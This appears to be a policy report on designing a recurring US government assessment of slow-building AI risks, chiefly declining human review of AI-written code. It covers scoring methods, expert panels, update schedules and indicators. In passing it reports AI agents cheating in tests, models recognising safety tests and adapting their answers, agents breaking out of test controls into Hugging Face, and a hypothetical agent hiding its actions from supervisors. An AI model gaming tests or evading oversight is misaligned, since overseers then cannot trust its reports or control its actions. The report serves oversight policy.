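The public text should leave out material such as what spies have learned about Chinese laboratories, unfixed weaknesses in particular power stations or hospitals, details that would help someone build a weapon, and descriptions of how a company guards its models against theft. The annex should not contain the indicators, the authors' overall judgement or their confidence in it, because readers need these to compare editions.

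The October review shows why cleanly separating public and secret chapters is not enough. If hidden evidence makes a danger look worse, the public chapter is misleading even when every sentence in it is true. METR's disclosure rule partly addresses this, and an assessment could go further. Wherever the secret annex changes the assessors' view, the public chapter should state whether the annex makes the risk look higher or lower.

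Commercial secrets are not a matter of national security and need separate treatment, so that a company cannot hide an embarrassing figure by having the government classify it. Publishing industry averages gives little protection when there are so few companies. Suppose three developers report what share of AI-written code a person reads, and the assessment publishes an average of 40%. The company that reported 30% can work out that the other two average 45%, while the public cannot tell which company checks least. It is better to publish this figure for each company by name and withhold only details of method that would help a competitor build a stronger model.

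### Authors and powers for the 2028 assessment

The Comptroller General should sign the American assessment, and a permanent team at GAO should write it. This puts the author outside the executive branch, so a president could neither dismiss the official nor require White House clearance. GAO can already subpoena records from private parties when a law gives it a right to see them, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, so the mandate needs only to create that right for company data. GAO could not impose the fine in the draft mandate, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Comptroller General cannot exercise executive power. The Justice Department would have to ask a court for the fine, but GAO would still have its subpoena if the department declined.

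GAO is weak on technical skill because its staff are mostly auditors and policy analysts. The team would need to borrow model testers from NIST (the federal standards agency) and hire outside researchers on fixed contracts. An administration can end a loan when it wants to, so the contracts should cover the essential work. A committee of the National Academies would review the draft, which is faster than writing it.

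| Matter | Rule for the 2028 edition |
|---|---|
| Company figures | Each of the largest developers supplies them by 31 March 2028, and a senior executive signs a statement that they are accurate. |
| Inspection | The team may check the figures on site, see the records behind them and interview staff without managers present. |
| Conflicts of interest | Authors hold no shares in AI companies and have taken no pay from them for two years. They publish their personal ties. |
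| Secret material | The Director of National Intelligence writes the classified annex by 1 August. The public chapters rely only on unclassified sources. |
| Comments | Agencies, companies and the Academies committee receive the draft on 1 September and reply by 30 September. GAO publishes their replies. |
| Redaction | A company may ask GAO to remove a trade secret. GAO decides, and marks every removal with the reason. |
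| Delay | Nobody outside GAO may postpone the text or change it. A late comment does not move the 31 October deposit. |

The public chapters rely on unclassified sources because the executive branch controls classification. If the main text included secret material, intelligence agencies would have to clear it, and a slow review could delay publication past the election. The one sentence reporting the direction of the annex's findings may still cause a dispute. If the agencies object to it, GAO should publicly note the objection.

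Congress is the remaining threat to GAO's independence. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half. The last Comptroller General's term ended that December, and a successor who serves a full 15-year term would probably sign all three editions. Congressional leaders recommend candidates, but the president chooses the nominee. A compliant Comptroller General could weaken the series for more than a decade, so the Academies committee should publish its review on the same day as the assessment, whether or not GAO has accepted its advice.

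## Describing and scoring an AI risk that builds slowly

The GAO team would have the companies' figures by 31 March 2028 and would then have to turn them into an entry that a senator or a hospital manager could use. For a sudden danger, it could borrow the scoring method of Britain's National Risk Register, which officials explain in detail. That method works poorly for a danger that builds slowly. Three other methods work better, but each has gaps.

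Shrinking human oversight is a good test for all four. Suppose that in 2026 people at the largest AI developers read 60% of AI-written code before it went into use, and that the share falls by a quarter every year. The December 2028 edition would report 34%, the 2032 edition 11% and the 2036 edition 3%. Suppose also that each year staff can explain the design of fewer of the experiments that AI agents run. All figures in this case are illustrative.

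### How the UK register scores a risk

The department responsible for a risk begins by writing its reasonable worst-case scenario. According to the UK Government's guide, the 2026 scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has up to half the population falling ill. The scenario gives planners something concrete to prepare for. It also specifies how severe an event the department is scoring, which matters because a mild pandemic is more likely than a severe one.

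Next the department estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the register's five-year window. The window is two years for malicious acts because those threats can change much faster. For storms or dam failures, officials rely on data and models. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. In both cases, they convert the resulting percentage to a score from 1 to 5.

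Officials then assess the impact in seven areas: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Under the UK Government's 2025 method, they score each from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and combine the seven scores into one. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

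| Score | Likelihood within the window | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Above 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The last step is to plot the risk as a dot on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Each likelihood band covers chances about five times higher than the band before it. The top band starts at only 25% because officials regard every risk in the register as fairly unlikely. A pandemic, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, is near the top right corner. Officials also rate their confidence in the scores, and on each risk's page they draw lines from the dot to show the uncertainty.

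The method is clear and easy to repeat, but its likelihood scores are hard to compare because they cover different periods. A score of 4 means a 5–25% chance over two years for a cyber attack, but over five years for a pandemic. If the chance is steady, that is roughly 2.5–13% a year for the cyber attack and 1–6% a year for the pandemic. The cyber attack is therefore more than twice as likely in any given year, even though the UK Government uses a common scale so that readers can compare risks like for like.

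Scores can also change greatly without any new event. Officials rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure as minor, the lowest score, in January 2025 and as catastrophic, the highest, in July 2026. They said further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. The country presumably depended on its water supply just as much in 2025. The newer guide also describes the overall impact score as driven by the most severe consequences. This may be only a change of wording, or officials may now combine the seven scores differently.

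### Where a slow decline drops out

The matrix plots events that either happen within the window or do not, so a department cannot plot a trend such as "people read less code each year". It has to choose an event that the decline might lead to. Suppose it chooses an accident in which an AI agent makes a faulty change to software that hospitals and banks share. No person reads the change, and engineers take five days to find the fault because none of them knows the code. In 2028 the department puts the chance of this accident at 1.2% over five years, and estimates that it would cause 60 deaths and £2 billion of economic damage. That gives a likelihood of 3 and, if the economic damage determines the overall impact score, an impact of 4.

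By 2032 people read only 11% of the code, and the department puts the chance at 4.8%. That chance has quadrupled but is still in the 1–5% band, so the dot has not moved. Printing the percentage next to the score would show the increase but, as with the register's cyber scores, not the cause.

The five-year window also makes risks that grow quickly look small. Suppose the chance of the accident is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year, while the chance of a severe storm stays at 3% a year. Over five years, the storm has a 14% chance of happening and the accident 3%. Over ten years, the storm has a 26% chance and the accident 72%. Few risks would double every year for a decade, but the same problem affects any risk that grows quickly. By the time the risk looks large, the people who could have reviewed the code may have left.

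Some of the harm would also go unrecorded, because none of the seven kinds of impact covers whether people can still find out what an AI system is doing and change it. The economic score might improve for a while, because code that nobody reads is cheaper to produce. The decline in AI research is even harder to score. If a laboratory's staff no longer understand how they made their newest model, there is no outage or injury for a scenario to describe.

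Loss of control is hard to classify as malicious or non-malicious, a problem that is new to the register. If an AI agent hides its actions from the people supervising it, officials could treat this as a software fault and use the five-year window, or treat it as a hostile act, use the two-year window and try to estimate the agent's intent. Two departments could reasonably choose differently, and their published scores would not be comparable.

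### Criticism of the registers, and their defence

Researchers criticised national risk scoring before AI became a pressing subject. David Blagden's *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018) drew nine lessons from the UK approach. *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023), by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, used sample risks to show that rankings in national assessments depend on choices a government makes beforehand. These include the time horizon, the scenario and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. Governments seldom justify these choices in public.

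Boyd and Wilson also found that national assessments leave out almost all of the risks that could devastate humanity as a whole. They tested whether this was reasonable under deliberately cautious assumptions, discounting the future heavily and counting only harm to people alive at the time. Even then, the missing risks looked far more important than their absence would suggest. They recommended that governments involve the public and outside experts in setting the assumptions.

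Officials have a good answer to some of this. In the reply about loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office said the register's scenarios are chosen to inform emergency preparedness. The UK Government wants a representative set of scenarios, not a complete list of dangers, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm or an AI agent has cut off its electricity, so for this kind of planning it hardly matters if a scenario's estimated likelihood is a few points off.

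The defence works much less well for a slow decline, because the cause is most of what a government could act on. A generator does not bring back engineers who understand the code. People may also read the register as more than a planning tool, because the government's web page introduces it as outlining "the most serious risks facing the United Kingdom". A minister who takes that literally will think that any risk missing from the matrix is less serious than those on it, which include a pest that attacks ash trees.

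### Scenarios without probabilities

The UK Government dropped likelihood scores in its Chronic Risks Analysis, explaining that the usual probabilities are less effective for systemic and enduring risks. This is sensible because a chronic risk is already happening. Its chance of occurring at least once in five years is 100%, so planners instead need to know how far it will go.

The method has three stages. Officials first collect and test published evidence on the risk's current state. They then explore how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or writing new ones in workshops. Lastly, they map which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect each other, and build combined scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans.

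In the version that outside organisations can run themselves, participants pick several chronic risks, sometimes at random to help them notice unexpected connections, and write short scenarios in which the risks interact. They keep the most challenging scenario and follow its consequences outwards through three rings, covering two to three years ahead, three to five years, and five to twenty years. For each scenario, they list what they would change now, adapt to, take advantage of, keep doing and stop doing.

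For the oversight case, a workshop might combine AI with two other entries, skills shortages and the dominance of global technology companies. In the inner ring, developers move from reading every change to reading a sample. In the middle ring, they hire few junior programmers, because there is no longer much reason to pay them to read other people's code, which is how they used to learn. In the outer ring, only a handful of companies can repair the software hospitals run on, and only with their own AI systems. The register's method would probably miss the middle ring, where a government could most easily step in, for instance by paying for training.

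But nobody can say how likely these scenarios are, so a finance minister cannot use them to weigh the cost of training against the cost of a flood barrier. A scenario also cannot turn out to be wrong, because it is not a prediction. If a workshop in 2032 produced a gloomier scenario than one in 2028, readers would not know whether oversight had worsened or different people had attended. The government's guidance also warns against overly utopian or dystopian thinking, and suggests asking about the upside when a discussion goes too far in one direction. That probably makes for better meetings, but when the subject is loss of control, the extreme outcome is the reason for meeting, and a tactful facilitator could easily lead people away from it.

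### Asking a panel of experts

A Delphi study reintroduces probabilities by asking experts to estimate them anonymously over several rounds. After each round, participants see the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and can revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study divided AI risk into 24 domains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each domain they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

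Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies added no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average was still above 10% in five domains and at least 5% in all 24. The table shows the five domains with the highest expected severity.

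| Domain | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | 95% confidence interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

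The study is useful for assessing slow-building risks because it puts centralisation of power on the same scale as weapons, which the British register cannot do. It also covers the competitive pressure that leads companies to drop checks on AI's work. The experts thought practical safeguards would help much more with competition than with centralisation. One participant called centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to collect its benefits.

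The percentages are much less solid than they look in the table. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and only 163 completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. They chose specialists anyway because they doubted that general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart. Each domain had between 34 and 163 experts. Among participants who gave their type of employer, only nine worked for a frontier AI company, where people would know most about who reads the code.

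The definition of catastrophe is a bigger weakness. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe. One participant complained that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the total would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well for society. The British register also has a catastrophic band, but it starts at just over 1,000 deaths, a thousandth of the study's figure, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

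The experts also sometimes had different dangers in mind. The domain closest to the oversight case is loss of human agency, in which people hand key decisions to AI systems or lose the ability to shape their own lives. In written comments, one participant worried about suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support, another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents they had come to depend on, and a third gave gradual disempowerment a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. An average of these answers would be hard to interpret, and an official could not tell from it which problem to work on.

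The scale may also undercount slow harm. The organisers asked every expert to choose the three domains that worried them most, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these choices but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have weighed concerns the severity scale did not capture, or that some risks outside their own field were more prominent in their minds. They also accept that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social change. They rejected a horizon of ten to fifteen years as too uncertain, so the study has the same five-year limit as the register.

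A panel could still answer a question about the oversight case if the question were narrow enough. Suppose GAO asked ten experts for the chance that, by the next edition, an unread AI-written change will disable hospital software for five days. The answers are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is just under 11%, which scores 4 on the British scale. The median, the point that splits the group in half, is 3%, which scores 3. Neither figure shows that seven people think the accident unlikely and three think it a serious possibility. Saeri and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over how much probability to give to catastrophe, but they reported averages.

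### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often break a risk into parts. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, applies their usual formula to AI, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people or organisations that might cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability is any technical or institutional weakness that lets them succeed. Consequence is the harm that follows. The paper gives the example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk by making whole populations less vulnerable, without eliminating the virus.

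The formula suits one part of the oversight case well, because unread code is a vulnerability that hackers can use. Suppose hackers make 20 serious attempts a year on essential software, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a year. If developers read less code and the success rate rises to 2%, the expected loss doubles to $800 million. A government can then compare the value of restoring human review with the value of deterring hackers or repairing systems faster, which it can't do using the register or a scenario workshop.

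The Federation warns against treating the formula as a literal equation. It cites a 2008 paper by Louis Anthony Cox on the formula's limits for assessing terrorism, and notes that the parts do not vary independently because attackers adapt. In the example, hackers would notice that attacks were succeeding more often and might make 40 attempts instead of 20. Repairs would also take longer because fewer engineers knew the code, which might raise the cost of each successful attack to $3 billion. The expected loss would then be $2.4 billion, six times the original figure, even though developers had changed only how much code people read.

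A decline that nobody intends is harder to fit into the formula. If every team drops one check to save time and no hacker is involved, the threat is close to zero, so the formula gives a risk of almost zero. The Federation partly deals with this by counting institutional weaknesses as vulnerabilities. It also recognises that the categories can overlap for very capable AI, because poor oversight might allow an AI system to become a threat itself. The same failure would then appear in two of the three terms, and multiplying them would count it twice.

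*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a shorter briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests five questions to ask anyone who proposes an AI policy. The questions are who or what the proposal treats as the actor, what evidence it relies on, what kind of risk it is about, what evidence would change the person's mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. For the oversight case, these questions are more useful than the formula, since much of the argument about AI is over whether the systems are tools or actors. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as a tool will see unread code as a quality problem for the company that sells the software. But if the agent might have aims of its own, it could hide something in that code.

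### An entry that keeps disagreement visible

The 2028 assessment should use the register's method only for sudden events, and print the percentage next to the score. The entry for each slow-building risk should start with a measurement, such as the share of AI-written code that people read. This is a fact about the present, so the team does not have to estimate a probability, and readers who disagree about the danger can still agree on the number. The entry can then add the futures method's longer horizon, the Delphi study's spread of judgements, and the Federation's question about what would change people's minds.

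| Part of the entry | Illustrative text for December 2028 |
|---|---|
| Summary | People at the largest AI developers check a shrinking share of the code and research that AI systems produce. |
| Measured level | People read 34% of AI-written code before it goes into use, down from 60% in 2026. Staff can explain the design of 50% of AI-run experiments, down from 70%. Each company's figures appear by name. |
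| Amount | AI systems write four times as much code as in 2026, and people read more than twice as much. |
| Time to recover | The companies estimate that they would need nine months to return to the 2026 level. |
| If the trend continues | People will read 11% of the code in 2032 and 3% in 2036. |
| Linked sudden event | An unread change disables hospital software for five days. Six of the ten panel members put the chance before the next edition at 3% or less, one puts it at 5%, and three put it at 20% or more. |
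| Main disagreement | Some experts think AI reviewers can replace human ones. Others think that a reviewer and a writer with similar training will miss the same faults. |
| What would change minds | A trial in which people and AI reviewers check the same code for planted faults |
| Confidence | High for the code figures, low for the research figures |
| Classified annex | The annex makes the risk look somewhat higher. |

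The row on the amount of code prevents a misleading defence. If each year AI systems write twice as much code and the share that people read falls by a quarter, the number of lines people read still grows by half. A company could then truthfully say that its staff were checking more code than ever, even though they were checking a smaller share of it.

The time to recover is probably the most important figure after the share. A company that could return to full review in a month has chosen to save money and can reverse that choice, but one that would need three years has lost the ability, whatever its current figures look like. Nobody can measure recovery time as directly as the share, so GAO should ask each company to explain its estimate and check that the company still employs the people it would need.

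The main disagreement is over whether a fall in the share of code that people review is harmful. An AI reviewer does not get tired and may find faults that a person skimming a thousand lines would miss, so software could become safer even as people read less of the code. The opposing view is that people are the only reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The assessment should not settle this by its choice of heading, since the planted faults are a way to test it. The test would be less informative about AI research, where nobody has a list of the right answers.

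GAO should convene the panel from April to June 2028, after the company figures arrive, so that members judge real numbers and the team has July and August to finish the draft. The panel should have three groups: company staff, outside specialists, and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The entry should show each answer as a dot labeled with the person's group but not their name, and should not print an average. Readers should be able to see if company staff are consistently less worried than everyone else, which might mean that they know more or that they want to protect their jobs.

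Each side of a disagreement should write its own paragraph, of perhaps 100 words, because minority views tend to look weaker when someone who disagrees summarizes them. GAO would check these paragraphs only for factual errors. The Delphi study gave its participants histograms and raw comments between rounds, and the assessment would give the public the same material.

If the assessment prints both sides, an administration could quote whichever paragraph would require it to do the least. The team should therefore also state its own judgement and give its reasons, even when the panel is split. It should say how bad the trend looks over the four years until the next edition and over the twelve until the mandate ends.

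## Keeping the assessment current between elections

If the December 2028 edition takes 12 months to research and write, its evidence will be 12 months old on publication day. Without updates, that evidence would be 60 months old when the next edition came out four years later, and 36 months old on average over that period. Annual updates that take three months to prepare would keep the evidence between 3 and 15 months old, with an average of 9.

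The figures in the American example would be slightly more current, because the companies would supply them on 31 March 2028, eight months before publication. Without updates, they would still be 56 months old when the 2032 edition appeared.

### How much AI changes in that time

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

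Task length grows roughly 116-fold in four years if it doubles every seven months, and 4,096-fold if it doubles every four months. The table applies both rates to the average age of the evidence.

| Schedule | Age of the evidence | Average age | Growth in task length over the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edition every four years, 12 months to prepare | 12–60 months | 36 months | 35-fold to 512-fold |
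| Annual updates, 3 months to prepare | 3–15 months | 9 months | 2.4-fold to 4.8-fold |

In spring 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Four more years of growth would take that to about one working year at the slower rate, and to more than thirty working years at the faster one. The second figure is hard to take literally, since nobody could hire people to do such long tasks for comparison. But even at the slower rate, an assessment published every four years would, for most of that time, describe models that companies had long since replaced.

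### What task length does not measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve in which the chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

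A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire who knows nothing about the project.

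Work inside companies is messier than the standard sets of test problems known as benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's projections were converted from scores on another index, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

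In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful.

Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. A 116-fold increase in task length is a real change, but it does not mean a model is 116 times as capable.

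The longest time horizons are the least certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that the plausible range for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The calculation of how quickly an assessment goes out of date depends only on the doubling time, which is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although one kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The author could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

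Assessors need time horizons to judge how quickly their other evidence is ageing, but time horizons don't show whether people still check AI's work, whether a hospital could manage without AI, or who owns it.

### Annual editions, interim updates and rolling reassessment

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with an advisory panel from 30 countries, began as an annual publication, with its first edition in January 2025. A shorter Key Update was out by October, and Bengio wrote in its foreword that the field moved "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Another update followed in November and a full second edition in February 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the updates to capabilities advancing faster than an annual cycle could track.

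The October update covered only areas that had changed significantly, mainly AI's abilities and their implications for biological, cyber and oversight risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the leading time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Even a good interim update can understate AI's abilities several-fold within half a year.

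Full editions remain useful because they let readers see change across the whole subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) opens with what has changed since the previous edition, and each section lists updates and gaps in the evidence. But it reviews existing research, so it can show how a measurement has changed only if other researchers have repeated it.

Britain's AI Security Institute first published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on its own tests of more than 30 models since late 2023. It estimated that the length of cyber security tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. These tests are a better basis for a trend than a literature review because one organisation controls them, although companies can still refuse it a model. The institute has since warned British policymakers that monitoring of AI is advancing too slowly,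 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

The UK register uses a different remedy, rolling reassessment, which lets a department revise one risk without waiting for the rest. This spreads the work and keeps the internal version more current. The public benefits much less because it sees new scores only when an edition comes out, and the last two were 18 months apart. Between those editions, the score for a failure of water infrastructure went from the lowest to the highest, and any water company relying on the published register would have learned of the change late.

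Rolling reassessment also makes risks harder to compare. If one risk was scored in January and another the previous summer, part of the difference between their scores may be due to timing. An AI assessment that revised its indicators separately would need to print a date next to each one.

### The case against publishing more often

Frequent publication takes a lot of staff time. The October 2025 Key Update lists 55 writers, advisers and secretariat staff in addition to its advisory panel, though many of them probably gave only a few days. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and it has skipped several well-known models because it lacks the staff. If GAO spent every year preparing the next publication, it would have little time left to inspect companies.

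Readers also tire of reports. An annual AI report that mostly repeated the previous one would be an obvious candidate for repeal the next time Congress cuts reporting requirements.

The strongest objection is that annual reports can hide slow trends. Suppose the share of AI-written code that people read falls by two percentage points a year, and the measurement can be wrong by three points either way. An author could honestly report no clear change in four annual updates in a row while the share fell by eight points.

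Updating the assessment too quickly also causes mistakes. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as members, drew wide attention. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, security researchers then found exposed databases and showed that people were directing much of the activity. A government update written that week could have wrongly presented the episode as a milestone in AI autonomy.

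These objections are good reasons to keep the full edition on a four-year cycle. They are weaker against a short update that contains only measurements, costs much less, and always shows the change since the first edition next to the change since last year.

### Triggers

A trigger is a measurable event or threshold, fixed in advance, that obliges the authors to update the assessment or the government to act. Triggers let them respond between scheduled dates without constant publication.

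Most bodies instead respond to events at their own discretion. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Later that month, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September the panel had responded, pointing to weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and training, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

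Two months is reasonably fast for a scientific body, but the panel was responding to an incident, and a slow decline rarely produces one. For the three slow-building cases, someone has to set a numerical threshold in advance for when to respond.

Choosing a trigger for updating the assessment between elections is difficult. A fourfold increase in AI time horizons would set it off every 8 to 14 months, and officials would soon ignore it, while a total loss of human review would set it off too late for anyone to act. The threshold must also be one that companies cannot interpret for themselves, as Anthropic could with the early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed.

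### Indicators with real baselines

Some real figures that could serve as indicators already exist for the three slow-building cases, and all of them could mislead.

Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). This is close to the measure of oversight the 2028 assessment needs, but "steer" could mean typing a one-line request and never reading the result. The share also doesn't reflect volume. If a company makes 100,000 changes and 12% need no human, 12,000 changes are made without one. If it later makes 300,000 and 20% need no human, that number rises fivefold to 60,000, although the share needing a human fell only from 88% to 80%.

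A company could also raise its share without checking anything more. Agents that used to submit ten small changes could bundle them into one, and a person who looked at any part of the bundle would count as having contributed to all of it.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It showed how often AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, so an industry average would depend heavily on which models it included and how many people use each.

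The cheating rate could also fall because models recognise the tests, without their becoming safer in ordinary use. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Assessors would have to keep some scenarios secret and report how often models appeared to recognise them.

The best available baseline for oversight of AI research is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Every edition should use the same comparison period, because if a later one reported another doubling "since last time", readers could easily mistake a fourfold rate for a steady one. The evidence is also open to argument. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several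 plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

Dependence on AI is harder to measure, but medicine offers one example. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* quotes a finding that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 percent three months after they began using it. The figure appears to come from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The drop was therefore six percentage points, or about a fifth, so "6 percent" understates it. Patients may have differed between the two periods, so this study alone cannot show that AI caused the whole decline.

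The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* contains a series that somebody could continue to track concentration. It counts notable AI systems by the type of team that built them. Academic teams built 13 of 20 in 2014 and none of 21 in 2022, when industry alone built 20. But the count would be the same whether two companies or 20 had built those systems, and it doesn't cover who buys them.

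| Indicator | Real baseline | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes that need a human to steer or contribute | About 88% at Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Number of changes without a human; share that a person read in full |
| Runs in which AI agents cheat | 0.8% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 | Each model's share of use; how often models recognise a test |
| Speed of model improvement | About 2 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 at Anthropic, October 2026 | The range, 1.3 to 3 times; what the company redacted |
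| Doctors' detection rate without AI | Down about six percentage points after three months of AI support | The rate with AI; the number of hospitals |
| Notable AI systems that industry teams built alone | 20 of 21 in 2022 | Number of companies; each one's share of sales to essential services |
| Time horizon of the leading model | At least 16 hours, spring 2026 | The range, 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first edition would fill a column for 2028 and each later edition would add another, so a reader in 2036 could follow one row across the page.

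Some indicators will become less useful over time. The October 2025 Key Update used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, on which the best models' scores had risen from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. Bengio and colleagues already warned that models might have memorised some of the problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI had said by February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

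METR's page shows how to replace a worn-out measure. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it kept the old series, which runs to November 2025, available next to the new one. It also disclosed that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). A reader who compared an old figure for 2025 with a corrected one for 2026 would have underestimated the growth. The assessment's authors should therefore recalculate every earlier column whenever they correct a method, and leave the original figures visible.

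### Scoring the defence reviews

An assessment also contains forecasts, and readers will trust the next edition more if the authors have scored the forecasts in the last one. Cohen's tally of predictions in American defence reviews is a useful model. He gave each checkable prediction five years to come true unless the review named another date, and two-thirds of the 60 he could judge were simply true.

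The score overstates how well the reviews predicted the future. They averaged only about half a dozen checkable predictions each, because their writers preferred statements that could not be proved wrong. Cohen gives the example of a 1995 commission, which predicted that "new types of threats will develop and will arise with little warning".

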